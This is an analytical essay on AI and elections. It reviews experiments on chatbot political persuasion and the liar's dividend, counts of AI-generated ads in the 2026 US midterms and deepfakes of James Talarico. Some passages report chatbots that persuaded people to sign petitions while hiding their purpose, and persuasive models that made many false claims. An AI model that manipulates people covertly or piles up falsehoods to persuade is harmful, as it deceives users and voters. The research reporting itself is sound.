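The premise that people on the other side are extremely hard to convince looks weaker after two papers published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points overall, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Part of the difference between those two estimates arises because people who already agree have less room to move.

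A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which supports the worry about personalised conversation that Kapoor and Narayanan expressed in March 2023. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Filling the conversation with factual claims helped most, and the most persuasive combination got nearly 30% of its claims wrong. But when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of arguing at length rather than the reason it persuaded people, so the experiment is poor evidence that AI can make people believe a particular falsehood they are inclined to reject.

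For the *Nature* paper, which dealt with candidates, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Trump or for Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale of support, with about a third of it remaining a month later. The chatbots again persuaded opponents more than supporters. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). These points measure how warmly people rated a candidate, so the result doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides.

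A companion experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of more than ten points. This fits the limit Kapoor and Narayanan place on their argument, because voters usually have firmer views on a presidential race than on psychedelics.

Neither paper tests the premise about attention. The researchers paid people to take part, and in the *Nature* study participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a similar experiment, participants could not leave the page for the first 30 seconds. Real voters can close the window or never open it. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, although their participants stayed for an average of seven turns when they needed only two to be paid.

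The overall effect depends heavily on exposure, as a rough calculation shows. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information. If that share of the electorate talked to a chatbot built to persuade them, and each person moved three points, the average shift across all voters would be about 0.2 points at first and 0.07 a month later. The survey is old for such a fast-spreading technology, and a much higher share would change the result. A company that runs a popular chatbot also already has an audience, and Vargiu and Nai rightly ask who controls this capacity to persuade.

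There is now some evidence that changed opinions can lead to changed behaviour, although they may not always do so. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots, without revealing their purpose, tried to get people to sign real British petitions. The chatbots succeeded, but the people were again study participants, not voters who had sought out a political argument.

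### The liar's dividend

Kapoor and Narayanan set aside the liar's dividend, a way for AI to help a dishonest politician without anyone making a fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants saw a report of a real scandal about one of four politicians, two from each party, and most then saw a response that the researchers had written. The politician either said that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed his opponents for spreading a false story.

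When participants had read about the scandal in text, these claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively. In the first experiment, the share who opposed him fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims also raised support among voters of the opposing party, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people accept only falsehoods that suit their side. When participants had seen the scandal on video, only one of four tests found that the claims helped the politician.

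It is doubtful how much of this is due to AI. Claiming that something was fake did not work significantly better than a plain denial, which politicians could always make. But the experiments ended in November 2022, before most people had seen a convincing AI video. The share who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% to 8% in under two years, and claims that a real video is fake may have become more believable since. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) describe the earlier evidence on video as inconclusive. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues also used politicians who had left office, and they can't show how well a false denial would work once journalists and rivals challenged it.

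### The remedy

If demand limits misinformation, rules against AI content will do little. Kapoor and Narayanan say no quick technical fix or targeted regulation can solve the problem. They cite the historian Sam Lebovic, who links better public information to the larger task of strengthening democracy and its institutions. Simon and Altay similarly warn that focusing on AI can distract from the disenfranchisement of voters and the intimidation of election officials.

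The diagnosis is reasonable, but the essay offers little detail on remedies. Kapoor and Narayanan say that looking at demand is a much more effective way to find interventions, yet they name no specific policy and cite no trial in which better-funded journalism reduced demand for misinformation. Repairing institutions could also take decades. In their more practical June 2023 essay, they proposed that platforms share digital fingerprints of known fakes, so that one platform would recognise a fake that fact-checkers had already exposed on another.

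Measures aimed at supply can also work without changing demand. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw fewer voice clones from ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice-cloning software, after it began charging a dollar a month. Almost anyone could afford the fee, but paying it tied each clone to an identifiable account.

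## What happened in the elections of 2025 and 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that better tools would not make AI misinformation more effective, because voters would not become more willing to believe it. By 2026 the tools were much better and American campaigns were using them far more than in 2024. The prediction would be wrong if the new fakes also changed more votes than older kinds of falsehood, but that is much harder to observe than the use of the tools.

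There was little sign of that in 2025. Livernoche and colleagues found that harmful deepfakes drew a tiny share of views in Canada's election. In New York's mayoral race, former governor Andrew Cuomo drew widespread criticism for AI-made adverts about his rival Zohran Mamdani, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Cuomo withdrew one of them, and Mamdani won. The withdrawal fits what Daepp and colleagues heard in India, where people who made political content worried about their reputations. Such worries restrained campaigns much less in the American midterms of 2026.

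### Counting the advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, tracks political advertising on television and online. It published its first count of AI ads in May 2026. The count includes an ad if it carries an AI disclaimer, if news media or the data firm AdImpact have reported that it contains AI, or if the project's coders suspect AI and the team confirms it. AdImpact estimates how much the sponsor spent on showing each ad.

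| Date of count | Adverts | Spending | From Republican sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of adverts | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The first row comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the second from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), which also reports that the adverts ran in 34 states. By October, Republican sponsors accounted for 88% of the spending, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

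After the election, the total reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, which cites Tuquero's reporting for Poynter. Deck also writes that Republicans accounted for 90% of the adverts, but this is probably their share of the spending. For their share of adverts to rise from 81% to 90% in the last three weeks, at least 200 new adverts would have had to appear, all of them Republican.

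The 3,000-fold increase is measured from a very small starting figure. The project found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024, but it may have searched that election less thoroughly, since it described its AI count as new in May 2026. Even if the true 2024 figure was $5 million, 100 times that amount, spending would still have grown 37-fold.

The fall in disclosure is less certain. In May the project's coders had only just started looking for AI themselves, and most of the list came from disclaimers and news reports, so adverts with disclaimers were especially likely to be included. As the coders found more adverts by eye, the labelled share would have dropped even if sponsors had not changed their behaviour. However, most of the known AI adverts carried no label.

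AI remained a small part of political advertising. By late May, spending on congressional and governors' races had reached almost $2 billion, about a hundred times what the Wesleyan Media Project had traced to AI adverts. According to the project's *2026 Elections* (2026), advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October. That is more than three times the spending traced to AI adverts in the whole campaign up to that date. The AI figure is an undercount, as the project's directors say each time they report it.

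Some of the 220 adverts used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a picture of a handshake, while others used it to show an opponent saying things they hadn't said. The published figures don't separate the two, so nobody can compare them with the essay's finding that half of its cases were deceptive.

The partisan gap is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said his team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. If Democrats mostly used AI for background images, they would rarely appear in the count. Travis Ridout, another director, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to accept AI adverts because their leaders have praised the technology. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) credits the White House with setting the tone, as its staff regularly post AI-made images that flatter Trump and mock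 his critics. FiftyPlusOne cites a survey in which 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make a whole advert with AI and not tell the public.

### James Talarico's "dramatic reading"

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, released an online advert about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. In the advert, an AI copy of Talarico reads his old posts to the camera, though the committee could have shown them as text. The committee wanted to draw attention to what it called his "extreme statements" on gender, Christianity and the border, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026).

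Dale's CNN report, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, gives the fullest account of the 85-second advert. The synthetic Talarico reads from Talarico's real posts, including some from 2021 on transgender issues, race and religion, and one from 2013 about a Planned Parenthood event he had attended as a teenager. Between posts, the synthetic Talarico praises them with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico ever made these remarks. A narrator calls the performance a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and the end. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in a bottom corner for nearly the whole advert, but for more than a minute they are tiny and faint.

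The posts themselves are not a problem under the essay's test of deceptive intent, because Talarico wrote them. Choosing the most damaging ones is slanted but not false. A source close to the committee used this defence, telling Dale that these were Talarico's real words and that the committee had only "visualized" them.

The added remarks, by contrast, are invented speech attributed to a real candidate, which the essay normally counts as deceptive. They also change the advert's message by making the candidate appear proud today of something written five years ago, which a politician may since have come to regret or forgotten. The source did not comment on these lines.

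On balance the advert should count as deceptive because of the invented remarks, although a coder who gave more weight to the label could reasonably disagree. The committee's best defence is that the advert is an open parody. The words "dramatic reading" suggest a performance, and someone who hoped to pass the video off as real would be unlikely to label it. But the label only helps viewers who see it, and Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, missed it the first time he watched. He called the face and voice "hyper-realistic" and doubted that most people would immediately know the video was fake. The essay's yes-or-no coding does not suit a video that is mostly accurate, partly invented and barely labelled.

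The essay's cost estimates are also hard to apply to the advert. An actor could have read the posts for a few hundred dollars, but viewers would have known that he wasn't Talarico. Farid thinks that seeing the candidate appear to read them "lands differently". If he is right, an actor reading the same words would not have had the same effect, and comparing prices leaves out what the committee gained from AI.

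Later adverts went further. In June Citizens for Sanity, a pro-Trump group, announced that it would spend six figures in Texas on an advert in which an AI-generated Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things". Few viewers would think it was real. PolitiFact reported that in another of the group's videos he proclaims that Jesus was "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. Ken Paxton, who won the Republican nomination in May, ran an advert in which Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. A voter could easily believe the monologue was real, even though the crayon is obviously a joke. Talarico replied that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race".

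Republicans also did this to one another. Paxton's campaign showed his primary opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing happily with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, and called it satire in small text at the end. Cornyn's campaign put a third candidate, Wesley Hunt, in fake scenes with a Pomeranian to suggest that he was a "show dog", and didn't label them as AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, posted a fictional video of Trump and his officials crying in handcuffs.

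Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that reasonable people can disagree about what guardrails AI campaign material needs. They were mainly thinking of translations and better outreach. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Dale that campaigns increasingly see synthetic media as something to use openly rather than covertly. She expects both parties to adopt it because neither will want to be at a disadvantage. The essay's view that campaign use was mostly harmless therefore fits 2024 much better than 2026.

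### What the law covered

No federal law requires political adverts to disclose their use of AI. Thirty states require some kind of disclaimer, according to Greenwood, up from the sixteen that Tuquero found had legislated by 2024. Many of these laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and many cover only material meant to harm a candidate. FiftyPlusOne gives the example of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles who shared unlabelled AI videos. California law requires no disclosure if a video isn't intended to harm a candidate or deceive voters.

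Texas has one of the strictest laws. Since 2019 it has been a crime there, punishable by up to a year in jail, to make a deepfake and have it published within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The prosecution must also show an "intent to deceive". The law didn't apply to the committee's Talarico advert, which was released almost eight months before the November vote. If it had applied, the advert's label would have helped the defence. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a state bill requiring disclosure of AI in political adverts did not become law in 2025. Talarico, a state representative, says he tried to ban such deepfakes through legislation.

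Carr and Köhler had attributed the quiet of 2024 to both laws and the caution of campaign professionals. By 2026 there were more laws but also far more AI adverts, so caution had probably been the stronger restraint, and it weakened mainly in one party. The 2026 elections were also the first with enough AI content to test Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand for misinformation.

### Paying for an audience

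Advertisers can pay to get past the distribution bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan described. A television station or streaming service shows the advert to the chosen audience whether or not anyone would have shared it. The $137 million estimate covers what sponsors paid to have the adverts shown, not the cost of making the videos.

By mid-October, advertisers had spent an average of about $620,000 on airing each AI advert. If AI saved $5,000 on production, that was less than 1% of the cost of airing the advert. Kapoor and Narayanan are therefore right that cheap production can't explain much here. Advertisers who could spend that much on airtime could already afford actors, and AI doesn't make airtime cheaper.

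But in 2026 there were many well-funded sponsors. Advertisers spent over $112 million on the Texas Senate race in the three weeks after Labor Day, and outside groups paid for 82.5% of it. Paxton spent almost nothing. A party committee or rich outside group can buy an audience for a fake and gain more viewers for free through news coverage, while the anonymous forger people feared in 2024 had to hope that a fake would spread. Dale reports that the Republican committee sees little downside in deepfakes because even outraged coverage draws attention to the message.

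Sponsors also have reason to use AI for its speed. Greenwood points out that political advertisers work to tight deadlines, and cites a survey in which 83% of political professionals used AI at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. A quick response matters when an opponent's remark will be stale within days. The essay's cost estimates leave out the benefit of speed.

### Whether the advertisements worked

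Talarico beat Paxton in November. NPR reported after the election that AI adverts had not swayed voters, as Kapoor and Narayanan would have expected. But the results are weak evidence that the adverts did not sway voters. An advert could have gained Paxton a point without changing the outcome. Republicans also did badly in 2026 generally and paid for about nine-tenths of the AI advertising, so comparing candidates who had AI adverts on their side with those who did not largely means comparing Republicans with Democrats.

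Comparing Republicans only with other Republicans would help, but not enough. Parties spend most where they expect a close race or fear losing, so heavy use of AI could coincide with poor results even if the adverts worked. Voters in Texas also saw many other adverts about the same candidates. The Republican primary doesn't help either, because both Paxton and Cornyn used AI and one of them had to win. Washington Monthly (2026) similarly argues that Pratt's campaign in Los Angeles, as a single race, could not show whether AI adverts work.

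An experiment can separate these influences by randomly assigning what each person sees. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants ran one in which researchers added AI disclaimers to a range of real and fake videos. FiftyPlusOne reports that voters paid closer attention to videos with a noticeable disclaimer but trusted them significantly less and were generally less receptive to the message. It infers that AI adverts may backfire, so that a fake video of Talarico singing about gender transitions could make viewers more doubtful that he supports them.

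That may be true of adverts with a visible label, but only 27% of the known AI adverts had any label. The experiment varied the disclaimer, not the use of AI, so it can't show how an unlabelled deepfake compares with an ordinary attack advert. The most useful test would show some voters the synthetic Talarico and others the same posts as text on a screen with a narrator. The difference between the two groups would be the effect of the fake face and voice, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is about.

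The experiment helps explain the faint lettering. If a clear label makes an advert less persuasive, a sponsor has good reason to leave it off or make it hard to read. The experiment also suggests that a strict rule on label size could weaken deceptive adverts without changing what voters want to believe, although Kapoor and Narayanan expect little from targeted regulation. But a label also reduces trust in a genuine video if someone attaches it by mistake.

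Voters' disapproval alone doesn't seem to deter sponsors. In a poll by the same foundation, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something he never said. But people can disapprove of an advert and still absorb its message. Ridout warned that adverts may influence even voters who recognise them as AI, just as deepfakes influenced people in the experiments with warnings.

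FiftyPlusOne suggests that Pratt's videos, many of them made by fans, were better at exciting people who already liked him than at winning votes, and that the reward was money, followers and a national profile. Winning over opponents may therefore not have been the sponsors' main aim. FiftyPlusOne's account fits closely with the argument about demand, because the viewers were willing believers. Videos that convert none of their viewers can still have an effect, since a candidate can spend the money they raise on persuading other people.

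The midterms also gave voters more reason to doubt genuine material. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worried about this as much as about people falling for fakes. When journalists in Texas asked whether AI had produced a picture of Crockett in front of a huge crowd, her campaign would not answer directly. In Los Angeles, one of Pratt's opponents ended an advert with the line "No AI was used in the making of this video."
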